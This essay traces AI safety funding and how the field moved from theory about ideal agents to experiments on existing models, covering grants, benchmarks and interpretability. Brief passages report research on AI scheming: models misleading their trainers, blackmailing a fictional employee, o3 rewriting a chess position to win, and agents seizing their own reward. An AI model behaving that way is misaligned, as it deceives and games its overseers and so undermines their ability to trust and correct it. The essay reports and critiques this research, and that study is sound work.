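The decision followed an unusually thorough review. MIRI chose five of its best recent results in "agent foundations", its theoretical research on how a highly reliable AI would reason. Most were about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. Four technical advisers, Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei, reviewed the four results that MIRI had written up, two to each result. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and one of its staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand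 the research.

Most reviewers thought the work was technically non-trivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, whose reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it.

The professors' reviews mainly helped to assess how much progress MIRI had made, so this was not simply a case of established academics rejecting an outsider. The advisers also judged whether the research would make AI safer, and they were neither eminent nor new to the subject. All four had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out that year. They agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if someone built very powerful AI through deep learning within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these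 questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. He may have understood the work better or just shared more of its assumptions.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. That may have been right, but it left funders with no quick way to tell whether the research was good. In a later post, *MIRI update and fundraising case*, MIRI argued that alignment might be many times harder than building AI, in which case the world was putting its research effort in the wrong place.

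Some of the money Open Philanthropy gave MIRI was a reward for its early work. MIRI had written in depth about how to give AI the right values as far back as 2001, when very few others were paying attention, and the advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that it deserved support for this. Hanson's sequence would not predict that a funder would reward a pioneer whose current research it doubted.

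But MIRI's low standing did count against it. Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety, and that some avoided working on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It also worried that MIRI had little contact with universities and little practical experience of machine learning. That lack of experience was a reason to doubt MIRI's ability, while the fear of association was about its reputation.

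The next grant, in 2017, was much larger, at $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy explained that it had received a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for reasoning about unproved mathematical statements. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation with at least one close adviser and among machine learning researchers in general. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was so enthusiastic. Its advisers remained sceptical on balance, but Open Philanthropy now thought there was a real chance that MIRI's research would be extremely valuable.

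In this case, the reviewer's prestige helped people who had little of their own, but it is hard to tell how much of the change came from it. Logical induction was the one result that MIRI hadn't written up for the 2016 review, so Open Philanthropy had better evidence about the work itself by 2017. It had also made more grants in the field by then, and worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement.

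### Grants to Russell and Bengio

Open Philanthropy was funding eminent academics in the same years. These are its main grants to MIRI, to Russell's centre at Berkeley and to Bengio's institute in Montreal, now called Mila.

| Year | Recipient | Sum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| 2016 | Russell's centre | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1,111,110 |
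| 2017 | Bengio's institute | $2,400,000 | 4 years | $600,000 |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 |
| 2019 | Russell's centre | $200,000 | 2 years | $100,000 |

Over these four years MIRI was promised the most, about $6.9 million, compared with $5.8 million for Russell's centre and $2.4 million for Bengio's institute. Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to MIRI added to its 2017 grant, so for a time MIRI was getting about $2.6 million a year. The smaller 2019 grant to Russell's centre was for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019). Good Ventures is a foundation that helped create Open Philanthropy and pays for many of its grants.

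Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) records a renewed grant to Russell's centre of $11,955,246 over five years, more than twice the original yearly rate. MIRI had received its largest grant from Open Philanthropy the year before. Mila got another $2 million over two years from Open Philanthropy for safety research.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit, which was more than any of them received. OpenAI had well-known researchers and access to the newest methods, so we can't use this grant to separate the effect of prestige from that of practical usefulness either.

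### Why funders backed well-known people

The reasons most often given for funding eminent professors are legitimacy and students. Open Philanthropy funded Russell's centre because it thought an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about and work on it. A doctoral student needs a supervisor and a university that awards degrees, and MIRI could offer neither. Much of an eminent professor's funding therefore pays for junior people who might not otherwise have entered the field.

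Eminent academics can also influence other funders. A manager at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research outside medicine, contacted Russell partly because of the 2015 open letter. Russell then argued for mentioning safety in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him might have more influence over government agencies than it had expected. It later supported his influence on the public too, recommending $17,000 to a publicity firm to promote his book *Human Compatible*.

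Bengio's grant rested more plainly on his standing in another field, deep learning. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave $1.6 million of the Montreal money to him and his co-investigators, and $800,000 to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. It called his group one of the world's "preeminent deep learning labs" and was excited to help it take up safety research. Bengio first spoke publicly about extinction nearly six years later. In the forum discussion *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one reader thought the really good news was that Bengio was leading the work, because he was "extremely credible" in deep learning. Another had heard that Krueger, his student, was one of the main people pushing for it.

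A reputation in deep learning is weak evidence that someone will choose research that makes AI safer, though it is fairly good evidence that they can train neural networks and run sound experiments. Open Philanthropy expected safety research to go best when it was closely tied to the latest machine learning, so it had a reason to value that skill apart from the fame. But Hill and colleagues' findings on pivots suggest that even very able researchers do less well at first when they move far from their previous work.

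An eminent recipient may also accept a grant without moving into safety research. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more concerned about proposals that nominally addressed safety but continued what the researchers would have done anyway. The 2015 grants made this easy because many lasted three years and averaged about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. A professor with a large laboratory could accept one without changing direction. Open Philanthropy had a similar doubt about the pioneers. It thought that eight of the 37 grants had gone to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, and that these people would probably have pursued similar projects without the money.

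A fairer test of prestige would have been to give the Berkeley and Montreal groups' safety papers to the same reviewers who read MIRI's, with the names removed. If the professors' papers had seemed no better than MIRI's, their advantage would have had to come from something else, such as their students or their influence.

### Much larger funds since 2022

In April 2022, after inviting proposals, Open Philanthropy awarded grants for alignment research on deep learning systems. Open Philanthropy gives the total as $15.7 million, while Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives $16.6 million. The recipients included researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Toronto and New York University, as well as Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, who had won $200,000 in the 2015 competition. By then a professor could have a record in AI safety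 as well as a reputation from other work, which makes it harder to tell which of the two helped win a grant.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. By then it had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. That is roughly $100 million a year, about 15 times the size of the whole 2015 competition. The recipients were non-profits, universities and individuals, but the total doesn't show how much each kind got.

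Governments have become important funders too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it, so AI companies now help pay for outside research on making their products safe.

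The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* explains that staff scored each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the team's ability. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans, and then expert reviewers and a board chose 60. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

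The timetable may have favoured familiar names, because a famous applicant's ability is much quicker to judge than an unknown one's. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) set a deadline of 10 September for first applications and a date of 17 September for results. If the institute kept to that, its staff had a week to sort more than 800 proposals, many from subjects they didn't know well.

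Publicity about the winners gives a small sample to count. It covers six of the 60 projects.

| Project | Leaders | Position | Main subject beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero, founded by Bengio | Turing Award winner | Deep learning, then AI safety |
| Rules and incentives for AI systems | Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris | Named chairs at Yale and MIT | Economic theory |
| More predictable training | Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | Stanford professors | Physics; neuroscience and machine learning |
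| A mathematical model of misalignment | Ben Van Roy | Stanford professor | Machine learning by trial and error |
| Learning honest human preferences | John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | Stanford associate professor | Statistics |
| Whether models know they are being tested | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | Early-career group leaders | Security and safety of AI models |

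Senior academics led five of the six projects, and only LawZero and the early-career group had AI safety as their main subject. Ganguli already had some connection with it, as one of the recipients of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants. But the sample is biased. The UK AI Security Institute picked the first three projects to illustrate the range of its awards. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* announced the next two, and the ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, announced the last. Less eminent winners may have had nobody to publicise their grants.

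Even so, the institute clearly wanted newcomers, and it said that progress on alignment would need ideas from mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other subjects. Getting an economist's methods means hiring an economist, and most good economists have never worked on AI safety. Their standing in economics is therefore relevant evidence of their ability, at least for the part of the problem that resembles economics.

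A few eminent people both advise on these grants and receive them. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the Alignment Project's seven advisers include Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, both Turing Award winners. They also include two assistant professors and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that grew out of the AI safety community. Bengio's own organisation won a grant, though the institute says its reviewers and board made the final choices, while the advisers guide the fund's direction. Another adviser, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, has a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that supports the fund and has also paid for some of Bengio's safety research.

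Government science agencies have been less prominent. In Britain, two public research funders led the assessment of a separate set of grants on the safety of AI in everyday use. The UK AI Security Institute reports that more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, from which an expert panel and then the institute chose 20. According to Transformer, American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most non-profits in the field depend on private donors. British funding may not be steady either. The institute had planned to open another round of the Alignment Project in summer 2026, but later described a similar programme that year as unlikely in *The Alignment Project*.

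People with no standing can get money through training programmes. The best known is MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors and is funded largely by donors close to effective altruism. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. A small forerunner at MIRI received $150,000 for programmers who wanted to retrain in AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. Applicants can now enter the field without a professor's reputation, but they still have to impress a mentor who is established in it.

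### Did newcomers take the pioneers' money?

When a grant competition has a fixed budget, every grant to a professor leaves less for other applicants. The first round in 2015 had a cap of about $6 million of Musk's money, so at least some of the rejected applicants must have lost out to the 12 professors. But Musk said he gave the money because the professors supported the open letter, so without them the competition that funded MIRI and Bostrom might not have existed.

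MIRI's finances are also evidence against displacement. Its income was $1.6 million in 2015. In 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget with $1.25 million a year, which implies a budget of around $2.5 million. MIRI was growing just as Russell and Bengio were receiving their first large grants. It might have grown faster if they had not entered the field, but Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant in 2016 mainly because it doubted MIRI's research, not because it was short of money.

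Bengio's LawZero is the best recent evidence that prestige influences funding. Its money from Canada and Germany could total several times what the Alignment Project gave to all 60 of its winners, and it is hard to imagine two governments offering that much to an organisation with a little-known founder. But they would probably not have given the money to MIRI instead. Bengio had also chaired the governments' own report on AI safety, which gave them better evidence about him than his prizes did.

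These very large grants may be a bigger threat to junior researchers than to MIRI. A government that has put most of its AI safety budget into one eminent scientist's institute has less left for open competitions, whose would-be winners are mostly unknown. LawZero will hire junior researchers, but they will work on its founder's approach, whereas winners of an open competition can propose their own.

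## Who changed AI safety's research agenda: professors, companies or funders?

People who award or attract grants influence what a field studies, because grants pay for particular kinds of research. In the early 2010s, much technical research in AI safety, including MIRI's, used mathematics to study how an ideal intelligent agent would reason. Most technical researchers in the field now run experiments on existing models. Eminent newcomers may have caused this change, as the content claim implies, but AI companies and a few large donors were also gaining influence in the same years.

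### From ideal agents to existing models

Early AI safety researchers had no dangerous AI to examine, so they reasoned about hypothetical ones. One example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists can prove things about such agents. Some theorists studied what would happen if such an agent could rewrite its own code, or could bypass its reward signal and give itself the maximum reward.

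Newer research usually starts with a trained model. One large topic is learning from human feedback, the method that made language models more useful. Another is robustness, which means keeping a system working properly when its input is unusual or designed to fool it. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model, and evaluation researchers test what it can do and how it tends to behave.

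Many people in the field welcomed the change. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Nine thought the field had relied too heavily on theoretical arguments, particularly Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Four said the same of the field's research, though mostly its past research. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, but none of the people McLean approached there were available for an interview.

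Evan Hubinger, one of the 17, defended MIRI's approach. He said that when MIRI did much of its theoretical work, nobody had a highly capable general-purpose model to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. He thought experiments had become the better choice because models were now much smarter. If he is right, researchers might have changed their methods even if no professor, company or funder had pushed them to.

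Surveys of published papers give a rough picture of the present mix of research. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found a marked increase in research from 2015, the year of Musk's donation, but deep learning was also progressing rapidly then. They still considered value alignment (getting AI to act on human values) the most important long-term topic.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, collected by November 2023. The largest group developed algorithms and tested them on data. The next largest trained simulated agents to behave safely, and the third offered ways to test systems, such as benchmarks. About 10% presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments. Of the risks the review categorised, the papers most often addressed noisy or unusual data and least often addressed undesirable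 behaviour, a category that includes most of the pioneers' concerns, such as agents that resist correction.

These proportions depend heavily on which papers the survey included. It searched for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering. It left out online forums and most preprints, where the pioneers and their successors often publish. The survey therefore shows that academics study many kinds of safety, but it can't show that they used to study ideal agents and then stopped.

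Agent foundations, the original programme, has become a small part of AI safety research. A rough count in September 2025 found about 620 full-time technical researchers at 68 organisations, about twice as many as an estimate for 2022. Only about eight of them worked at groups devoted to agent foundations. MIRI was no longer one of those groups, because it had turned from technical research to public advocacy in 2024.

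Grouped by type of organisation, that count includes about 130 people in university groups, 90 at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 50 at the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the others worked at non-profits and start-ups. The university figure is probably too low. A member of Russell's centre objected that the centre had about 18 technical researchers, not the 10 listed, and that many academics work on safety without belonging to an AI safety organisation. The count also lists one non-profit twice.

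Estimates for companies vary even more. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), Olson reportedly counted 373 people working on safety at four companies, or 3.4% of their staff. Reports put OpenAI's safety staff at around 200, whereas the 2025 count included 15 technical researchers there. Most of that gap probably comes from differing definitions, since a safety role can mean anything from alignment research to removing abusive content.

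### What universities reward

Doctoral students need publishable results within a few years. Reviewers can judge a new algorithm by comparing its performance with that of older ones, but a theory of how an ideal agent should reason about itself is much harder to assess. Academics who took up AI safety therefore had a reason to choose short projects with measurable results, whether or not those addressed the most important problems.

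The papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh collected fit this explanation, but their search focused mainly on peer-reviewed work, so it was bound to find the kind of research that reviewers accept. Safety researchers who had little to do with peer review are a better test. Krueger asked some of them in 2023 why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. According to Transformer, they told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy and nobody wanted to. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper.

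But Apollo and similar non-profits also work mostly by experiment. If researchers who avoid academic peer review also turned to experiments, peer review can't have been necessary for the change, though it may have strengthened the trend inside universities.

Forums lack agreed standards of rigour, so a researcher who publishes there can gain standing by inventing a new research direction, using impressive mathematics that leads to no useful result, or winning the approval of well-known insiders. Working on measurable problems at least makes this harder.

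### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Researchers who work on measurable problems can also go wrong by measuring the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues argued that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

The researchers began with the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted sum of these results that varied most from model to model. This capability score captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings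 are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
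| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −67% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability, so a company could improve its results on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. More capable models did worse on sycophancy. Since larger models alone won't fix that problem, it is a better subject for safety researchers.

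One reply is that researchers can compare two safety methods on the same model, so that the model's general ability doesn't affect the result. Ren and colleagues answered that people tend to drop such precautions once a benchmark becomes popular. This had already happened in research on robustness to corrupted images.

Another reply is that some of these benchmarks were useful for a different purpose. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, had a correlation of 78%. Its creators wanted questions difficult enough to test whether human experts could get truthful answers from an AI that knew more than they did. The main result of such an experiment is how much a method of supervision helps the humans, rather than the model's own score. Ren and colleagues objected that researchers often used the benchmark just to improve models' answers. Their correlations come from models that are weak by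 today's standards, so anyone using them to judge current research would have to recalculate them first.

Ren and colleagues thought some researchers described their work as safety to win grants, but they didn't put the blame mainly on academics. They thought companies did the same for public relations. They also wrote that people often accept a paper as safety research because a famous safety researcher or a company's safety team produced it. Prestige earned within the field can therefore also affect what counts as AI safety. Ren and colleagues criticised the pioneers' abstract arguments about alignment too, as a poor guide to which problems would remain as models improved.

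### What companies control

Less than a decade ago, a university laboratory could train a language model on a handful of specialised chips. By 2025 a leading model needed more than 100,000, according to Transformer. Krueger said many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. But employees at some companies reported having little more access than academics.

The companies also keep the inner workings of their leading models private. Academics who want to study a model's inner workings may therefore have to use a weaker model, without knowing whether their results apply to the leading ones.

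Companies also decide what their own staff can publish. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, said the company had left room for research with no commercial use even as its commercial side grew. Around 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind became stricter about what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything that might look bad. He said this affected which projects people would start, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company may block. Another former OpenAI researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

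This control has limits. Anthropic has published unflattering experiments in which its own models misled their trainers or blackmailed a fictional employee. Secrecy in AI safety didn't begin with the companies. MIRI kept back results, partly for fear of helping others build more powerful AI, and Ajeya Cotra, one of McLean's interviewees, thought it had been too secretive. Companies can give the same reason, and outsiders can't easily tell when it is the real one.

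Companies may soon have more say over evaluations as well. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan to set up a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027. Researchers would have a strong reason to work on any tests it adopted, because companies would need people to design and run them.

Companies had both the means and a motive to change the field's questions. A model that follows instructions is easier to sell, whereas a proof about an agent that nobody can build doesn't help sales. This motive explains why companies spent so much on learning from human feedback, but it doesn't explain the evaluations and experiments that make their products look dangerous.

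### A small circle of funders and researchers

Donors close to effective altruism fund much of the field's non-profit research and many of its training programmes. If these donors favour a topic, students can learn it, find a job working on it and get grants to continue, all without persuading anyone outside that circle that it is worth studying.

In a 2024 study, Ahmed and colleagues described people in this circle as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They argued that the community's forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. Members then take its ideas into companies, universities and government. The moderators of one forum, the Alignment Forum, ask would-be members to earn the trust of existing ones, and say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

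Ahmed and colleagues chose to study only this community, not researchers who focus on the harm AI already does, so their work can't show that the AI safety community is unusually closed. Shared values also don't make the community's conclusions wrong. McLean found more disagreement among the 17 experts than an outsider might expect. Seven broadly accepted that misaligned AI might take over, for instance, while two explicitly rejected this. But all 17 were already at least somewhat worried about existential risk, and eight thought the field was too insular.

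### Lessons from talking apes

Researchers who share a worry may also be too quick to see evidence for it. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) made this criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*, about research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its makers didn't intend. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute, and Christopher Summerfield is also a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford.

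They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Many researchers were convinced that apes could form sentences. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim seemed to produce signs almost at random until he got what he wanted. Funding collapsed after Terrace published his results.

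Summerfield and colleagues thought that research on scheming also relied too much on striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. In one experiment, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did, which may show only that they follow instructions. In other experiments, a model had to complete a task at all costs but also to shut itself down. It wavered between the two, but the same behaviour would not have worried anyone if the conflicting instructions had been about something harmless, such as which dessert to recommend.

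Summerfield and colleagues accepted some of the evidence for scheming. When researchers asked OpenAI's model o3 to play chess against a much stronger program, o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as possible cheating, and these might just have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues wanted better experiments because they took the risk of scheming seriously.

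A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed that measuring how often a model misbehaves requires good controls. But he thought some experiments had a different purpose. If a company says that its model always follows certain rules, one clear violation disproves the claim, however artificial the situation. He added that the blackmail study was openly presented as a stress test. He also defended words such as "believe" and "pretend". Another researcher agreed, arguing that it is hard even to define deception without saying that one party wants another to believe something false.

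This is a good defence of stress tests, but it doesn't justify using them as evidence of how often models scheme in ordinary use. The critique also shows what an established newcomer can contribute. Experimental psychologists have long experience of mistaking an animal's responses to a trainer for understanding, and Summerfield and colleagues used that experience to ask for better methods without asking the field to stop studying the question.

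### Interpretability and its two sets of latecomers

Interpretability is an example of how professors, companies and funders can together influence a research area. In *mechanistic* interpretability, researchers try to work out the steps by which a model turns its input into an answer. For example, a language model given "ABABA" may predict that B comes next. Researchers traced this prediction to components that locate an earlier A and use what followed it.

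*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) tells the history of mechanistic interpretability from the point of view of language researchers. Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term in 2020 while studying models that classify images. At the time, most interpretability research on images highlighted the pixels that had most affected a model's answer. Olah wanted a name for a more ambitious approach, which was new to research on image models.

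In 2021 members of his group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Language researchers had been publishing analyses of such models since at least 2016, had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018, and had their own track at a major conference from 2020. But many of the people who now joined mechanistic interpretability did so because they were worried about existential risk, and they came from outside language research or outside machine learning. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing, in case the results helped others build dangerous AI. Many language researchers didn't know that this community existed.

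When AI safety researchers began to publish at conferences, language researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering known methods. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Probing means training a small model to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a larger model's internal activity. Language researchers had learned years before that a badly designed probe could seem to find more information in random numbers than in a trained model. Anyone who hadn't read their papers could easily trust the results of such a probe.

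Sometimes the wrong people got credit. Activation patching is a method that copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. A popular guide by Neel Nanda traced it to a 2022 paper, although researchers had used it on neural networks in 2020. In this case, newcomers with less academic standing but a fast-growing movement behind them overlooked the work of established specialists.

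Many language researchers then adopted the newcomers' label, "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe explained why: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The pizza refers to student societies at elite universities that discuss existential risk over meals. The label now has at least four meanings: finding the causes of a model's answer in its internal workings, any study of those workings, any work by people from the safety community, and all interpretability research. Some scientists could therefore join the field without changing their research, as in nanotechnology.

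People worried about extinction have the opposite complaint, that academics dilute the aim. If the label covers all research on how language models work, a study of grammar counts as much as a search for hidden goals. They have a similar complaint about alignment in general, because the methods most academics adopted made models more useful but gave little reason to trust them.

Each group therefore sees the other as the latecomer, and both are right about the dates, because each starts the history with its own field. Language researchers remember safety researchers entering their subject several years after it began, while safety researchers remember academics ignoring the dangers of AI until alignment became popular.

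Saphra and Wiegreffe nevertheless credited the safety community with making interpretability popular, and said that its discovery of how the components in the "ABABA" example work together went beyond earlier research. There are also signs of cooperation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) had authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several non-profits, and universities such as Harvard, MIT and Tel Aviv. They included Atticus Geiger, who had used activation patching in 2020, and Nanda.

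Companies had the most influence at the start. The term came from OpenAI, and other researchers often chose what to try next based on Anthropic's results. In 2023 Anthropic reported promising results with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Many other groups soon followed. Effective altruist charities helped the topic spread by giving millions of dollars in grants for it. According to Transformer, Hendrycks called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them.

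Hendrycks may be right about why interpretability grew so fast, but many experts also thought it was promising. Six of McLean's 17 interviewees chose it as one of the most useful research directions, more than chose any other, though two spoke against it. Hubinger thought it was the only way to be sure a model wasn't deceiving people. Cotra wanted more work on testing models' behaviour instead, because she doubted that interpretability would make the necessary breakthroughs in time. The interviews don't show whether these answers reflect good reasons or a shared fashion.

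Enthusiasm has since declined in places, and Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that it was pulling back from some of this work. Saphra and Wiegreffe had predicted that the safety community might one day lose interest and move its funding elsewhere, but that other researchers would continue. If that happens, the academics who adopted the label late may keep the subject going after some of the people who popularized it have left.

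### How much did established academics change?

The most eminent newcomers, Bengio and Hinton, arrived too late to have started the move towards experiments. They didn't speak publicly about extinction until 2023. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in 2016, the best-known early paper on learning from human preferences in 2017, and Olah's first work on mechanistic interpretability in 2020. The people who led the change were mostly young researchers, and many of them worked at companies.

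Russell has the best claim to have changed what the field studies. In 2000 he and Andrew Ng published a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out someone's goals by watching what they do. In 2016 he and colleagues at Berkeley extended the idea to a person and a machine who cooperate although only the person knows the goal. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started part of their search from 11 influential papers on AI safety, and Russell was an author of at least three.

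Russell's case partly supports the content claim, since he was an eminent scholar who brought an older method into a new field, where it became one of the main topics. Learning from human feedback is closely related to that method, because both infer what people want instead of having a programmer specify it. But much of Russell's work was theoretical, so it doesn't explain why the field turned to experiments. Christiano and his co-authors showed that their version worked on deep learning systems, and companies then had a commercial reason to adopt it.

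Companies, funders and professors are hard to separate completely because some of the same people worked in all three groups. Of the four advisers who reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy, Amodei and Olah later went to Anthropic, while Steinhardt now leads a university research group. All four had bet early that deep learning might produce very powerful AI, and already had problems and methods to work on when capable models appeared.

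Those models are probably the main reason for the change, as Hubinger suggested. Companies come next, because they built the models and control access to them, and funders then helped some topics grow faster than others. Established academics probably account for a small part of the change in research questions but a larger part of the growth in papers, since they supervise students and their universities reward publication. The best-known early experiments on learning from human feedback and on mechanistic interpretability came from companies rather than university laboratories, which suggests that professors did not cause the turn to experiments.

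## Should AI safety recruit eminent scholars from other fields?

Russell, Hinton and Bengio took up AI safety because they were worried about AI. Some people in the field want to recruit other eminent scholars, if necessary by paying them a lot. *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn, 2023) proposes a prestigious fellowship that would pay people such as winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics about $5 million for a year's work on alignment. A panel of leading alignment researchers would decide whom to invite. Fellows could start with a two-week retreat and get longer offers if it went well. Colbourn approached people and organisations that might have run the fellowship, but none took it on. By the time he published the plan, he thought a worldwide halt to the development of very advanced AI was more urgent.

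### Does ability carry over?

Yudkowsky had already rejected this kind of plan in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He thought "geniuses" from fields where people can quickly tell good results from bad ones might not do equally great work without that feedback. He also thought they had chosen fields where others could easily recognise their ability, even if humanity needed them more elsewhere. In alignment, he wrote, they probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties were or be able to judge their own work. He thought funders couldn't judge it either unless he evaluated everything for them, and he didn't have the stamina for that.

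Yudkowsky conceded that very talented people are more likely than a random person to make an important contribution, especially if they are in their twenties, genuinely interested and have done the reading. He also wrote that in a world that survived, half the people going into string theory would have gone into alignment instead. So he doesn't object to physicists as such, but he doubts that money can give people the interest and judgement they need.

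His best point is about feedback. A mathematician whose proof has a gap will probably hear about it from a colleague, but someone who trains an AI to be honest may not learn for years whether it would stay honest once it could lie without being caught. His claim about funders is weaker, because if only he can recognise good work, nobody else can check whether he is right about the newcomers.

Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), disputes some of the assumptions behind Yudkowsky's argument, though it doesn't discuss hiring eminent people. Christiano thought researchers could learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures before the stakes became extreme. He doubted that Yudkowsky had any special expertise in how research makes progress. He wrote that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that existing fields routinely solve, so its difficulties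 with alignment were little evidence of how hard the problem was. He also thought that in almost every area of research it is much easier to check an answer than to find one. He made this last point about research by AI systems, but if he is right, funders should be able to judge newcomers' work too.

Christiano agreed with part of the worry. In many fields researchers choose problems that are just within reach, whereas nobody has made sure that alignment is solvable. He thought many alignment projects avoided the main difficulties because people drifted towards tractable problems. Companies can probably also build valuable products without solving alignment, so they may not have to solve it until it is too late.

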